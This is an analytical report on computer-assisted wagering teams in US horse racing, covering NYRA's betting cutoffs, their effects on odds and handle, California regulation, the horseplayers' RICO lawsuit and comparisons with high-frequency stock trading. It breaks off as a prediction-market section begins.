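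On July 28, 2021, during the Saratoga meet, NYRA began requiring the teams to place their win bets a few minutes before the start. The teams stopped betting in the win pool, as Hegarty (2021) reported in *NYRA puts restrictions on win pool for computer-assisted wagering programs*. Over the next three weeks, the win pools were about 12% smaller per race. Average handle per race across all pools was $2.01 million both before and after the change.

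The 12% fall is about what one would expect if the teams left and nobody else changed their betting, since Elite and RGS customers supplied about 14% of Del Mar's win pools in 2022. The unchanged total is weaker evidence because growth in betting could easily have hidden a drop. The three weeks included the Whitney Stakes card, which drew a record $37.0 million, and the amount bet per NYRA race was already 9.2% higher than the year before. If win bets made up a quarter of all betting, for example, a 12% drop in them would lower the total by only 3%.

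### The 2026 rule

NYRA extended the limits to its other pools in February 2026. Press accounts differ on how many minutes before the start the cutoff falls and whether the teams must stop betting or only slow down.

Accounts of the cutoff differ by a minute because the countdown clock drops the seconds. TrueNicks explains that the clock changes from 2 to 1 with 1 minute 59 seconds left, and by the same logic it changes from 3 to 2 with 2:59 left. Hegarty put the 2021 cutoff at three minutes and NYRA put it at two, but both meant the same moment. The clock counts down to the scheduled start, and the horses then take time to load, so retail bettors have about three minutes to bet after the "one-minute" cutoff.

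When NYRA announced that CAW would "cease," it defined CAW as more than six bets per second. A team that slows to six can therefore keep betting until the gate opens. After the cutoff, the teams face the same speed limit as everyone else, with no cap on the size of a bet, according to Daily Racing Form's *NYRA to further limit computer-assisted wagering in near future* (2025).

| Pool | High-speed betting ends when the clock shows | Afterward |
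|---|---|---|
| Win | 2 | Six bets per second at most |
| Late pick 5 and pick 6 | Never allowed | Retail only |
| Other pools | 1 | Six bets per second at most |

The limit is six bets per second because large tracks treat that as the most a sophisticated customer could send with generally available tools, while the teams' own software can send hundreds, according to Daily Racing Form's *NYRA sets date for implementation of further computer-assisted wagering restrictions* (2026). The tracks also write the threshold into their contracts with the teams.

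The limit affects some bets more than others. If a team sends a separate bet for each combination, it needs 15 seconds to cover all 90 exactas in a ten-horse race, but 14 minutes to cover all 5,040 superfectas. A team that likes one horse, or one exacta, can still bet a large sum on it at the last second.

The rule took effect on February 5. NYRA suspended it the next day for upgrades to the tote system and planned to restore it on February 11 (Hegarty 2026, *NYRA temporarily suspends CAW restrictions*). Most of the published results start from February 11. In the first race on February 5, a team put $206,700 on three win bets about a minute before the win-pool cutoff, and all three lost. Because the money arrived so early, other customers had time to see the odds move and bet on the other horses at longer odds.

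### What an early deadline costs a team

A team that has to bet early must guess how everyone else will bet, because most of the money has yet to arrive. Take the earlier $100,000 win pool with a 16% takeout, and a horse with a 30% chance of winning. Suppose the public is equally likely to end up with 20% or 27% of its money on that horse. A team that can wait to see the public's share bets $3,200 at 20% and nothing at 27%, where a bet would lose money on average, so it expects to make $194 per race. A team that has to bet before it knows the share does best by betting about $1,400 every time, and expects to make $66 per race.

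About 20 teams were betting in NYRA's pools before the rule. Two quit, which accounts for the vast majority of the drop in CAW betting, according to Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026). The others cut back somewhat. Jack Jeziorski, who runs a NYRA subsidiary that measured the results, said they now send most of their bets just before the cutoff. Some stop there, but "quite a number" keep betting after it at six bets per second.

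Because two customers accounted for most of the difference, another track that copied the rule could get a very different result. Del Mar, for instance, took 46% of its Elite betting from one player in 2024. The two teams may also have moved their money from New York to other tracks instead of leaving racing, which would raise retail bettors' losses at those tracks.

### Smaller swings in the odds

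To measure late odds changes, NYRA worked with the Thoroughbred Racing Protective Bureau, a subsidiary of the racetracks' trade association. The resulting volatility index is the average deviation in odds changes across all the horses in a race. A score of zero means the odds did not move. In NYRA's exacta pools, the index averaged 5.95 in January 2026 and 2.59 from February 11 to May 25. The day before the rule took effect, two races scored above 12.

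The size and speed of the drop make the rule the most likely cause. But the baseline is a single winter month, and a given bet moves the odds more in a small winter pool than in a large spring one. The same months of 2025 would have been a better baseline. NYRA has explained the index only in general terms, so an outsider can't convert a fall of 3.36 points into dollars on a winning ticket.

Even if the index is sound, it measures how far the odds move late, not how much retail bettors lose. Most of the teams' money still reaches the pool, only a few minutes sooner. In the earlier example, a team's $3,200 bet cuts the payout on a horse from $4.20 per dollar to $3.74. A customer who bets after the cutoff can see the $3.74 payout and decide whether to accept it, but someone who bet earlier still gets the lower payout.

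NYRA did not set out to change who wins. "That's not really in our purview at all," its chief executive, David O'Rourke, told reporters in May. Retail bettors should still have lost a smaller share of their bets, because the teams' share of handle dropped from 20–22% to 12–13%. If the takeout is 20% and the teams get back 90% of their bets, the retail loss rate falls from about 22.7% to 21.4%. NYRA could check this against its records but has published only the odds and the betting totals.

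### What happened to betting

The changes in the table are from the same period of 2025. Retail means everything that NYRA does not count as CAW.

| Period in 2026 | Total handle | CAW | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | −23.9% | about 5 points of the fall | the other 19 points |
| February 11–May 28 | about −12% | −48.4% | −2.6% |
| Belmont festival, June 3–7 | $199.9 million, +1.1% | $22.1 million, −44.7% | $177.8 million, +12.7% |
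| Saratoga, July 3–5 | $69.9 million, +1.7% | $9.2 million, −40% | $60.7 million, +13.8% |
| Saratoga to midpoint | $477.1 million, −0.4% | $68.4 million, −29% | $408.7 million, +6.8% |
| Saratoga, whole meet | $905.4 million, +3.5% | $129.7 million, −24.2% | $775.7 million, +10.2% |

The first quarter was bad mainly for reasons other than the rule, which covered only about half the quarter. NYRA canceled nine days of racing because of the weather and moved many of the replacement dates from weekends to weekdays. Wagering also fell by about 7% nationally. That figure comes from subtracting the second-quarter totals in Thoroughbred Daily News' *U.S. Wagering Declines During 2026 Second Quarter* (2026) from the running totals in The Racing Biz's *July wagering handle lags 2025* (2026).

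The percentages for February 11 to May 28 come from Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules* (2026). The article also reports that NYRA's total handle fell 3.4%, but that doesn't fit its other numbers. If the teams accounted for 21% of the betting and cut theirs by 48.4%, the total would fall by about 10% before any change in retail betting. The article also gives 3.4% as the fall for the whole US market, so it probably mixed up the two figures.

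The rule may not be the only reason the teams bet less. NYRA's chief financial officer, Renee Postel, told a state oversight board that a drop in CAW betting accounted for a $32 million decline in handle in the first half of the year. She blamed the drop on tax law changes as well as the new limits, according to TrueNicks' *NYRA Details Belmont Park Reconstruction, Business* (2026). She was probably referring to a 2025 federal law that lets gamblers deduct only 90% of their losses from 2026 on. Someone who wins $1 million and loses $1 million in a year owes tax on $100,000. That would hurt a high-volume bettor at any American track, although most of Elite's customers live abroad. If taxes were a large part of the cause, CAW betting should also have fallen in 2026 at tracks that did not change their rules.

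### Did retail bettors come back?

NYRA got its first good news at the Belmont festival. Thoroughbred Daily News reported in *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* (2026) that the teams bet $17.9 million less than in 2025, retail customers bet $20.0 million more, and the total rose slightly. But 2025 was an easy year to beat. Bad weather that year forced NYRA to move two major turf races from Belmont Stakes Day to the next day, and handle on Belmont Stakes Day fell to $101.9 million from $125.8 million in 2024, according to Daily Racing Form.

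Bettors wagered $116.1 million on Belmont Stakes Day in 2026, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *Belmont Stakes Day Generates More Than $116M In Handle*. Betting that day rose by $14.2 million, but the festival's total rose by only $2.1 million, so betting on the other four days fell by about $12.1 million, or 13%. Part of that fall came from the return of the two turf races to Saturday. The festival's total was only 1.2% higher than in 2024, when it lasted four days instead of five.

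Saratoga is the better test because it is much longer. It had 45 days of racing in the summer of 2026 and 44 in the same weeks of 2025, but 464 races in both years, according to Daily Racing Form's *Saratoga 2026* (2026), so the extra day doesn't explain the 3.5% rise in handle. The extra day helps explain why NYRA could announce a record, since no Saratoga meet had lasted as long. Average daily handle was $20.1 million, 1.2% more than in 2025 but less than the $20.6 million that Horse Racing Nation's *Saratoga's summer-meet handle declines from 2024* (2025) gives for the shorter 2024 meet.

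Better weather certainly helped. NYRA ran 206 races on turf, up from 176, and rain forced only 17 onto the dirt, down from 33. Turf races averaged 8.66 runners, 1.33 more than dirt races, and bigger fields attract more betting. For the 30 additional turf races to explain the whole $30.7 million increase in handle, each would have had to bring in about $1 million more than a dirt race. That is over half of what customers bet on an average Saratoga race, so turf probably accounts for some of the increase but not all. To explain the $72 million rise in retail betting, each would have had to add $2.4 million, which is more than the average race takes in from all bettors.

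The timing of the gains also suggests that conditions mattered. Retail betting was up 14% in the second half of the meet, compared with 7% in the first, while the fall in CAW betting narrowed from 29% to 18%. The second-half figures come from subtracting the midpoint totals in Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026) from the final ones. The rule was the same throughout. Something that helped both groups, such as good weather or stronger races, is a simpler explanation than growing confidence among retail bettors, which would not explain the smaller fall in CAW betting.

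Other tracks offer a rough comparison. US handle fell 4.5% in July, while Saratoga's was down only 0.4% at its midpoint. Del Mar, the other big summer meet, made no comparable change in 2026 and finished its summer with average daily handle up 0.2%.

Retail betting should grow somewhat when the teams bet less, because retail bettors lose their money more slowly. The teams' share of Saratoga betting fell from 19.6% to 14.3%. If the teams get back 90% of what they bet and the takeout is 20%, a retail bettor who keeps rebetting a $100 bankroll until it is gone would bet $461 in total instead of $446, or 3.5% more. The other two-thirds of the reported 10.2% growth in retail betting must come from better racing, from people betting more because they trusted the odds, or from how NYRA classifies its customers.

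Whatever caused the rise in retail betting, it was large enough to make up for the lost CAW business. At a host fee of 6% to 8%, the $41.3 million that the teams withheld would have earned New York racing $2.5 million to $3.3 million. The additional $72 million from retail bettors would earn $4.3 million to $5.8 million at the same rate, and Angst (2026), in *Dollars & Sense*, notes that tracks usually earn more per dollar from retail bets. In the winter and spring, NYRA had no such gain to offset its losses.

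### Which bets count as retail

Jonathan Stettin, the handicapper who publishes Past the Wire, welcomed the Saratoga results but asked how NYRA had counted them. Suppose a known CAW team bets $10,000 at six bets per second after the cutoff. NYRA's definition would not count that as CAW activity. If NYRA applied the same definition to its betting totals, it would move the $10,000 from CAW to retail betting, even though the same team had bet it with the same model. A team could also give up its rebate on a bet it particularly liked and place it through an ordinary account.

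NYRA can avoid the first problem. Jeziorski told reporters how the teams behaved after the cutoff, so NYRA must be able to identify the bets they place at low speed, presumably with the help of Elite's member codes. But Stettin had not seen an explanation of the method, and nobody can trace a bet that a team places under another customer's name.

The error is largest if the teams didn't reduce their betting at all and the whole $41.3 million was counted as retail betting. True retail growth at Saratoga would then be $30.7 million, or 4.4% instead of 10.2%. Under the same assumption, the festival's retail growth would be 1.3% instead of 12.7%. So relabeling could explain almost all of the increase at the festival, but not all of the increase at Saratoga.

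### How to settle it

NYRA already holds the most useful evidence. It could publish betting by account rather than by speed, so that a team's bets would count as CAW betting even if it sent them slowly. It could also compare pools within the same races. The win pool has had a cutoff since 2021, while the exacta and trifecta pools got theirs only in 2026. If the new rule attracted retail money, retail betting should have grown faster in exactas and trifectas than in the win pool. Weather, turf and field size can't explain such a difference, because they are the same for every pool on a race. The comparison would overstate the effect if customers moved money from win bets to exactas, but NYRA could also check for that in the account data.

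Comparing retail return rates before and after February 11 would show whether ordinary customers lose less. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the tax change, researchers would need data on the same teams' betting at other tracks. NYRA could also run an experiment by switching the limit on and off on randomly chosen race days. A few weeks would be enough to measure odds swings and retail losses, but not whether customers come to trust the pools, which O'Rourke says "could potentially take years."

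### Autumn at Belmont Park

Bettors wagered just under $14 million on the rebuilt Belmont Park's opening day, September 18, 2026, according to Daily Racing Form's *Belmont re-opens with world-class racing, much fanfare* (2026). The comparable 2025 meet, held at Aqueduct, averaged $7.8 million a day, based on the totals in Grening's *Belmont at Aqueduct all-sources handle down 10 percent* (2025). But the opening day was not typical, because it included the Jockey Club Gold Cup, one of the year's major races.

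The meet runs until December 6, and its final total will be hard to interpret. Belmont's new building was due to admit only about 6,000 people at first, and the 2025 meet's total was already 10.3% below 2024's. The winter meet starts on December 10 on a new synthetic track, which NYRA expects to produce bigger fields. Handle in the first quarter of 2027 is therefore likely to beat the weak first quarter of 2026 whether or not the CAW rule is working. NYRA has raised purses for the winter, but purses are a poor guide to betting. Nationally, they rose 1.6% through July while handle fell 4.5%.

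### What other tracks have tried

Del Mar and Santa Anita copied New York's 2021 rule and left their other pools open. Starting July 31, 2025, after a weekend of sharp late changes in win odds, Del Mar closed its win pool to the teams two minutes before post time. Its president, Josh Rubinstein, said the track had first tried to encourage the teams to bet earlier, according to Daily Racing Form. Santa Anita adopted the same cutoff for its fall meet in September.

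Santa Anita's results look worse than New York's did in 2021. CAW betting fell by $8.5 million, but only about $2.6 million of that was in the win pool, so most of the drop came from pools the rule didn't cover. Either the teams lost interest in a track where they couldn't use the win pool, or something else about the meet put them off.

Keeneland instead raised its minimum bets in April 2026, from 10 cents to 50 cents for a superfecta and from 50 cents to $1 for a pick 3. Keeneland's Jim Goodman told Daily Racing Form that he wanted to reduce the advantage of some CAW groups in the superfecta. Buying 1,000 superfecta combinations used to cost a team as little as $100 and now costs at least $500.

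The higher minimum also rules out some very small bets that used to be the most profitable size. Suppose a combination has $2 on it and would return $1.26 per dollar. The most profitable bet is about 25 cents, and a 50-cent bet lowers the payout enough to leave almost no profit. But a $100,000 superfecta pool in a ten-horse race has an average of $20 on each combination, and at the same return the best bet is about $2.45, well above both the old and new minimums. The change therefore protects only the least popular combinations. It also costs small bettors more, since someone who plays four horses in every order now pays $12 instead of $2.40. Past the Wire's *Keeneland's CAW Fix* (2026) predicted that the change would not stop the teams.

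Horseshoe Indianapolis, a casino-owned track, left the teams alone and put "probable odds" on its screens for the public. A Daily Racing Form tool estimates these odds from betting trends as the start approaches. The track's general manager, Eric Halstrom, said they had made everyday customers more confident about win bets. NYRA is working on something similar. It has released dashboards of past tote data and plans a live version. Elite's Scott Daruty said his group was programming a raw data feed that any customer could use.

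Cutting takeout would change the price of betting, as would Hong Kong's idea of charging more for late bets. Marshall Gramm wants American tracks to begin with trifectas and superfectas, where the teams get their largest rebates. If a track cut its superfecta takeout from 22% to 18%, charged an 8.75% host fee and left 1% for the platform, the team's rebate would drop from 12.25% to 8.25%. Its net price would stay at 9.75%, while everyone else would pay four points less. The track would bear the cost, collecting $18 instead of $22 on every $100 that customers bet at its own windows.

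## What regulators and courts have done

NYRA, Del Mar and Santa Anita set their own limits on computer betting. California's regulator has argued against severe restrictions. Seven horseplayers have asked a federal court to treat the arrangement as racketeering.

### Who can keep a team out

Under the Interstate Horseracing Act, a computer-assisted wagering (CAW) team usually needs the consent of the track, the racing commissions where the race is run and where the bet is accepted, and, in most states, the horse owners' group. Any of these parties can refuse, but bettors have no representative among them.

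State commissions have the broadest power. Elite Turf Club acknowledged in its 2024 letter that the California Horse Racing Board could bar Elite's customers from the state's pools if the board had a valid regulatory purpose and did not act arbitrarily. Elite's own estimate that its customers add 2.5 percentage points to the retail takeout would probably help the board show such a purpose.

*Horsemen seek dismissal of Churchill suit* (Hegarty, 2008) reports that when Churchill Downs sued several owners' and trainers' groups, the groups told a Kentucky judge that they had an "ironclad right" to stop a track from sending its races to outlets in other states. But in California, purses get about half of the host fees, so owners there lose purse money each time they use this veto.

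Elite holds a US license from North Dakota's racing commission and an international one from Curaçao. Those regulators oversee the platform, but most of the people who lose to its customers live elsewhere and bet through other companies. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the national body that makes rules on drugs and track safety, has no jurisdiction over betting.

A state that does act may have to defend its decision in federal court. Texas bans online betting, but Churchill Downs began offering it there through TwinSpires and did not comply with the state commission's order to stop. The attorney general sued in state court, and the company had the case moved to federal court, Daily Racing Form reported in April 2026. The commission's director believes Churchill wanted a federal case that could weaken state limits. The dispute is about retail betting, but a commission that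 barred the CAW teams could face a similar case.

### The California hearing

The California board publicly discussed computer betting on June 20, 2024. According to Thoroughbred Daily News' *CHRB June Meeting*, Bill Nader of the horse owners' group told the board that the teams supplied about 25% of the state's betting and got back 90% to 92% of their stakes. At a 20% takeout, those figures imply that the teams cost retail bettors an extra 3.3 to 4 points, well above Elite's 2.5.

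Elite's president, Scott Daruty, said a CAW share of 15% would be fine but he would start to worry at 30%. The handicapper Jonathan Stettin argues in Past The Wire's *Not a Problem to Be Solved* (2026) that Elite had already reached 30%. But his figure is from 2021, and the teams' share at Santa Anita was 22.9% in the year to June 2025.

One board member, Oscar Gonzalez, asked whether Elite would open its books. Daruty agreed, except for individual customers' bets, and added, "There are no secrets here." In September Elite answered 20 questions in a letter, which the board published. Elite said its owners had no stake in any of the teams, and it had not hired or paid any leader of the board or the owners' group in the past decade. But it kept its profits confidential and offered only to explain its business model to the board and others in racing.

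Horseplayers had proposed cutting the average takeout to 12% and ending rebates. Elite replied that its customers would keep betting but that their handle "would decrease materially", which means that much of the teams' volume depends on the rebates.

Nader told the board that the owners and tracks had already agreed to change the teams' prices, starting with Del Mar's summer meet. The tracks and owners also made later changes, including Santa Anita's fee increase and the 2025 win-pool cutoffs.

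### "Not a problem to be solved"

In April 2026 the board's executive director, Scott Chaney, told a conference of racing commissioners that CAW was "not a problem to be solved". He called California's betting economy "increasingly fragile" and said it could not withstand an experiment that sharply cut the teams' betting. Daily Racing Form reported that most of the other panelists also saw the teams as something to manage.

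Chaney has a point about the cost. By Daruty's count, Santa Anita's 2025 cutoff lost $750,000 in host fees over 16 days, or about $47,000 a day. California's purses depend entirely on betting, while many other states add casino money. At the 2024 hearing, Pat Cummings, who then ran the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation, had drawn the opposite conclusion from that dependence, telling the board it should be pushing for reform as hard as anyone. If retail bettors leave, California has no casino money to make up the loss.

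Chaney spoke two months before NYRA reported its first gains in retail betting, so the case for a trial is a little stronger now. A small trial of ten randomly chosen race days under a cutoff would cost about $470,000 at Santa Anita's rate, before counting any extra retail betting.

Chaney also said that "past-posting", or betting after the start, "doesn't exist". He blamed the industry for failing to correct the rumor, and called some of the horseplayers who complain to his office "unhinged". Cummings, who moderated the panel, replied that the details often don't matter once customers have formed an impression. The board could address the rumor by checking a sample of races against the tote company's time-stamped logs and publishing the results.

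Stettin argues that the board cannot afford to regulate the betting its industry depends on. The board's budget supports part of his argument. At the 2024 meeting, the board adopted a formula under which Santa Anita would pay about $7.9 million and Del Mar almost $5 million toward the board's costs of just over $18 million. The two California tracks that earn the most from the teams would thus cover about 70% of their regulator's costs. The board would have trouble paying its staff if those tracks closed, though that doesn't prove it favors them.

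### The horseplayers' lawsuit

Ryan Dickey, a Colorado man who used to bet about $100 a week, filed a federal lawsuit in the Eastern District of New York on October 24, 2025. Judge Joan Azrack has the case, according to his law firm, Hagens Berman. Churchill Downs objected that TwinSpires customers had agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration instead of court. In February 2026, Dickey's lawyers amended the complaint to add six plaintiffs from six other states and Dickey's bets on another site. Five of the seven plaintiffs used TwinSpires, so the arbitration clause could still limit their claims against Churchill Downs.

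The defendants are the Stronach companies (including AmTote and Elite), Churchill Downs, United Tote, NYRA and Racing and Gaming Services. The plaintiffs did not sue the teams, whose members they can't identify. They want to represent everyone in the United States who bet on Thoroughbreds without a CAW account in pools that included CAW money. The judge would have to certify that class before they could.

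Their main claim uses the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress passed in 1970 to fight the Mafia. Private plaintiffs who win under it collect three times their damages plus legal fees, but they have to prove that the defendants ran an enterprise through a pattern of particular crimes. The *First Amended Complaint* relies on two theories:

- **Fraud:** The defendants used the mail and the internet to promote the pools as neutral while giving the teams advantages that the public didn't have.
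- **Illegal gambling:** State laws allow pari-mutuel betting on races. The teams' privileges turned the pools into something else, which no state has authorized.

The gambling theory has the larger consequences because, if a court accepted it, most big American tracks would have been running illegal gambling businesses for years. The Stronach companies warned that the suit could "devastate an entire industry", according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *Stronach-Owned Entities Respond To Class Action CAW Lawsuit*.

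The complaint also includes three general claims, for wrongly taking property, unjust enrichment and conspiracy, and ten claims under the laws of the plaintiffs' seven states, mostly consumer protection laws. These claims don't require proof of racketeering, so some could survive if the RICO claim fails.

### The claims and the answers

In December 2025, the defendants gave their main answers in letters to the judge, which Thoroughbred Daily News' *Two Sides Spar in CAW Lawsuit* describes. The table also includes Elite's answers to the California board.

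| What the plaintiffs allege | What the defendants answer | What both sides accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Price:** Rebates let the teams profit from bets that would ruin a retail bettor | Rebates are an ordinary reward for big customers, like a free hotel room | The teams get rebates that most customers don't |
| **Speed:** The teams have dedicated links and priority in the queue | Their bets go through a tote hub like everyone else's, and anyone with the technical ability may bet as fast | The teams' software bets far faster than a person can |
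| **Information:** The teams see pool data in real time and scan every pool | There is one data feed for everyone | The teams process the data faster |
| **Odds:** The odds on the screen are false because the teams will change them | Odds always move until betting closes | Late bets can change a payout after a customer has bet |

The price claim is the easiest to prove, because nobody denies the rebates. The dispute is over whether they are unlawful.

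The claim about information is weaker. The plaintiffs allege that the teams can compare a horse's price across many pools, but add that this is "not a special data privilege". That is close to the position of Elite, which says its customers cannot see individual bets or how much money came from each location.

The two sides disagree about how fast the teams could bet. The plaintiffs cite Charles Hayward, a former NYRA chief executive, who described the teams as having direct access to the host track's pool. Elite denies this. Tote records could settle the dispute, since they should show what path the teams' bets took and whether those bets had priority.

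The plaintiffs' own account of pool betting weakens their claim about false odds, because it explains that posted odds can change significantly until the race starts. They object that betting sites don't warn customers about the teams at the time of the bet. A warning would cost little, but fraud by silence generally requires a duty to speak. Stettin thinks the plaintiffs have a real grievance but doubts that a track owes bettors that duty.

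### What the defendants have admitted

No court has made any findings about these claims, so the plaintiffs rely on the defendants' own statements. The most important, Elite's 2.5-point estimate, is good evidence that the teams cost other bettors money, although Elite added that the figure did not apply to every track. It isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because equally skilled people working by hand would cost those bettors just as much.

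The plaintiffs also treat the restrictions at NYRA and Santa Anita as admissions of wrongdoing. NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, said the 2026 limits would make prices more transparent, which implies that they were less transparent before. But federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later precaution to prove that earlier conduct was wrongful. Allowing that would discourage tracks from tightening their rules.

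In their defense, the Stronach companies also told the judge that they work in a licensed market under close state and federal supervision. In Past The Wire's *The Other Side of the Rail on CAW Litigation* (2026), Stettin goes further, arguing that the companies cannot have hidden the rebates because regulators have reviewed them. That overstates what the companies have disclosed, since even California's horse owners don't see the rebates.

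### Can a bettor prove a loss?

In September 2026 the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs could not show identifiable financial losses (Conneller, 2026, *Churchill Downs, NYRA Fight ‘Rigged’ Horse Betting Pools RICO Lawsuit*). The judge had not ruled as of Conneller's September 23 report.

The average loss is easy to estimate but small for most people. At Elite's 2.5 points, Dickey would have lost $2.50 a week to the teams, or $130 a year. Joseph Paladino, an Illinois plaintiff, used to bet $1,700 to $1,900 a week and would have lost about $2,200 to $2,500 a year. Applying the same rate to the roughly $7.7 billion that retail customers bet in 2025 gives about $190 million, or almost $580 million after tripling. The national figure is rough because Elite based its estimate on Santa Anita's targets.

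An individual bettor's loss is harder to determine. The teams' bets change only what winning tickets pay, and they raise some payouts. In the earlier example, a team adds $3,200 to an underpriced horse in a $100,000 pool. If that horse wins, a retail customer's $100 ticket on it pays $374 instead of $420. If a horse with $10,000 bet on it wins instead, a $100 ticket on that horse pays $867 instead of $840. Over a few hundred races, some retail bettors will have collected more than they would have without the teams.

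Dickey's lawyers reply that they can calculate the losses precisely because the tote companies keep "meticulous, auditor-ready records". An expert could use the records to remove every CAW bet and recalculate the payouts, but could not tell from them what other people would have bet if the teams had stayed away. The plaintiffs would also have to separate the effect of the alleged privileges from the effect of skill, which is legal.

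These problems could also block the class action, because customers bet on different races against different amounts of CAW money. According to a Thoroughbred Daily News commentary, the case was far from certification and the racketeering claim would be hard to prove.

Stettin thinks a narrower claim would have had a better chance, namely that the posted takeout misleads customers because their real cost is higher. But the posted figure accurately states what the track deducts. When a pool includes skilled bettors, the rest lose more than that on average, and nobody can know the amount in advance. A track could still publish retail bettors' average loss from the previous year beside the takeout.

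### What "fair" means in each argument

The defendants mostly argue that if everyone gets the same information feed, what each customer does with it is up to him. The Stronach companies told the judge that the teams "simply crunch it differently". But the same feed is worth much more to a program that reads every pool than to somebody at the track waiting for the screen to show the pool they want. A team also knows about its own large bet, which is missing from the feed.

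O'Rourke said that NYRA's limit would put the teams on "the same playing field" as the public in how fast they can bet. The limit of six bets per second applies to everyone, but few people betting by phone will ever get near it. Elite also claims to offer equal speed, saying that anyone with the technical ability may bet as fast as its customers do, but its customers must also bet $20 million a year.

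The plaintiffs' best argument is about equal pricing. A rebate leads a team to bet more, which lowers other people's payouts from the pool. The Stronach companies compare rebates to airline upgrades and free rooms in Las Vegas, but a hotel guest's free room doesn't change what another guest wins at roulette. Stettin's comparison to a professional at a poker table is closer because poker players also win one another's money, though they can see who has sat down and can leave.

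If all bettors paid the same price, retail bettors would still lose most of what they now lose to the team. In the $100,000 pool, a team without a rebate costs them $899 on average. With an 8% rebate, the team bets more on the same horse and costs them about $1,060. Ending the rebate would therefore save them about $160, while the remaining $899 comes from the team's skill and timing. The saving over a full day of racing would be larger, because rebates also lead teams to back horses they would otherwise skip.

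Nobody in the lawsuit is asking for an equal chance of winning. Dickey's lawyers wrote that he "takes no issue with technological progress", and pool betting has always rewarded people who know more about horses. But customers may care more about how quickly they lose their money than about data feeds or queues. Nader's standard comes closest to addressing that concern, since he wants to keep retail bettors' effective takeout from rising too far. Santa Anita's targets imply a retail loss of about 22.5%, but the track set them and can change them. A state commission could require tracks to keep retail losses below a similar ceiling as a condition for accepting CAW bets, and check compliance against the tote records without deciding whether anyone had cheated.

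## Comparable evidence from stock, prediction and betting-exchange markets

Racing is one of several markets where software trades against ordinary people, and it is probably the most expensive for them. Stock investors lose a few cents per $1,000 to the fastest firms. Users of prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of elections, games and other events, seem to lose more than stock investors but less than horseplayers. Bookmakers avoid the problem by turning skilled customers away.

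### What speed costs stock investors

A share buyer knows the price before committing. Traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and anyone who accepts an offer to sell at £10.01 pays £10.01, whatever happens afterward. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that buy for slightly less than they sell for and earn the difference, called the spread. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, whose software trades in fractions of a second, had taken over this work on most exchanges. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the research, algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made posted prices more informative. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, agree that electronic trading lowered costs overall, but note that most of the savings came between the mid-1990s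 and the mid-2000s.

However, a posted price can go out of date. Suppose a market maker offers 100 shares at £10.01 and public news raises their value to £10.03. The market maker rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first gains or saves £2, even if everyone saw the news at the same moment. Each firm therefore has to buy faster equipment to keep up with its rivals.

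Ordinary market data include only the orders that succeed, so researchers could not see who had lost these races. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including the failed ones. They counted a race when at least two users tried to accept or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and some succeeded and some failed. The last three rows of the table cover the whole sample, and the other rows cover only the FTSE 100, the 100 largest companies.

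| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average share | 537, about one a minute |
| Winner's lead in the most common kind of race | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average prize | about £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Cost as a share of the money traded | 0.0042% to 0.0053% |

The top six firms made about 80% of the trades that took up old offers, but they had posted only 42% of those offers. So the money goes mainly from slower market makers to a few fast firms. The slower firms widen their spreads to make up for these losses, which raises investors' costs. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would be 17% cheaper without the races.

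Speed races in stock trading cost investors about 5 cents on $1,000 of shares. By Elite's estimate of 2.5 percentage points, a horseplayer who bets $1,000 loses $25 to the computer teams, 500 times as much, in addition to the takeout. Aquilina and colleagues concluded that ordinary households need not worry about the stock-trading races when they save and invest. They also estimated that these races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, though they extrapolated this figure from nine weeks of trading in London.

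### Why stock exchanges have not changed the rules

American stock exchanges earn very little from trading fees. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, put the average fee at a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade. The exchanges earn several times more by selling fast data feeds and renting out space next to their computers. Budish and colleagues estimate this income at $1.3–1.5 billion in 2022, based on 2015 accounts and assumed growth of 10% a year. Trading fees stay low because traders can easily take their orders to another exchange, but each exchange is the only seller of fast access to its own market.

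In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a remedy in which exchanges would collect orders over a small fraction of a second and then match them all at a single price. In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the firms that wanted the shares would have to compete on price instead of speed, and their bids would push the price toward £10.03.

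A betting pool already works somewhat like these stock auctions, since it pays everyone at the same final odds. But traders can put a price limit on an order in a stock auction, while bettors can't do so in a pool. Missing one stock auction also matters little because another follows almost at once, whereas the win pool on a race closes only once. Frequent auctions would therefore not help horseplayers, but letting them set a minimum payout for their bets would.

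As of 2024, no large established stock exchange had adopted the proposal. In the model that Budish and colleagues built to explain this, the first exchange to switch would win customers and could charge them more. Once others copied it, competition would push fees back down, and the exchanges would have lost their income from selling speed. The established exchanges therefore do best if none of them switches. Budish and colleagues think regulators could break the deadlock without ordering exchanges to switch, for example by briefly protecting the first one from imitators. Between 2015 and 2019, several exchanges instead proposed speed bumps, which delay some or all orders slightly.

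Racetracks face a harder version of this problem. In the model, an exchange with a better design would attract orders because investors' software automatically finds the best price for the same share across exchanges. Bettors can't compare prices for the same race in this way. When Oaklawn Park and NYRA restricted rebate shops in 2005, they lost betting to tracks that hadn't restricted them.

### Who wins on prediction markets

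A prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys at 55 cents already knows what a win will pay. Customers trade with one another, so one customer's gain is another's loss, as in a pool. Monthly trading on the two largest markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, reached nearly $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger, so researchers can calculate each account's winnings. Racetracks keep that information private.

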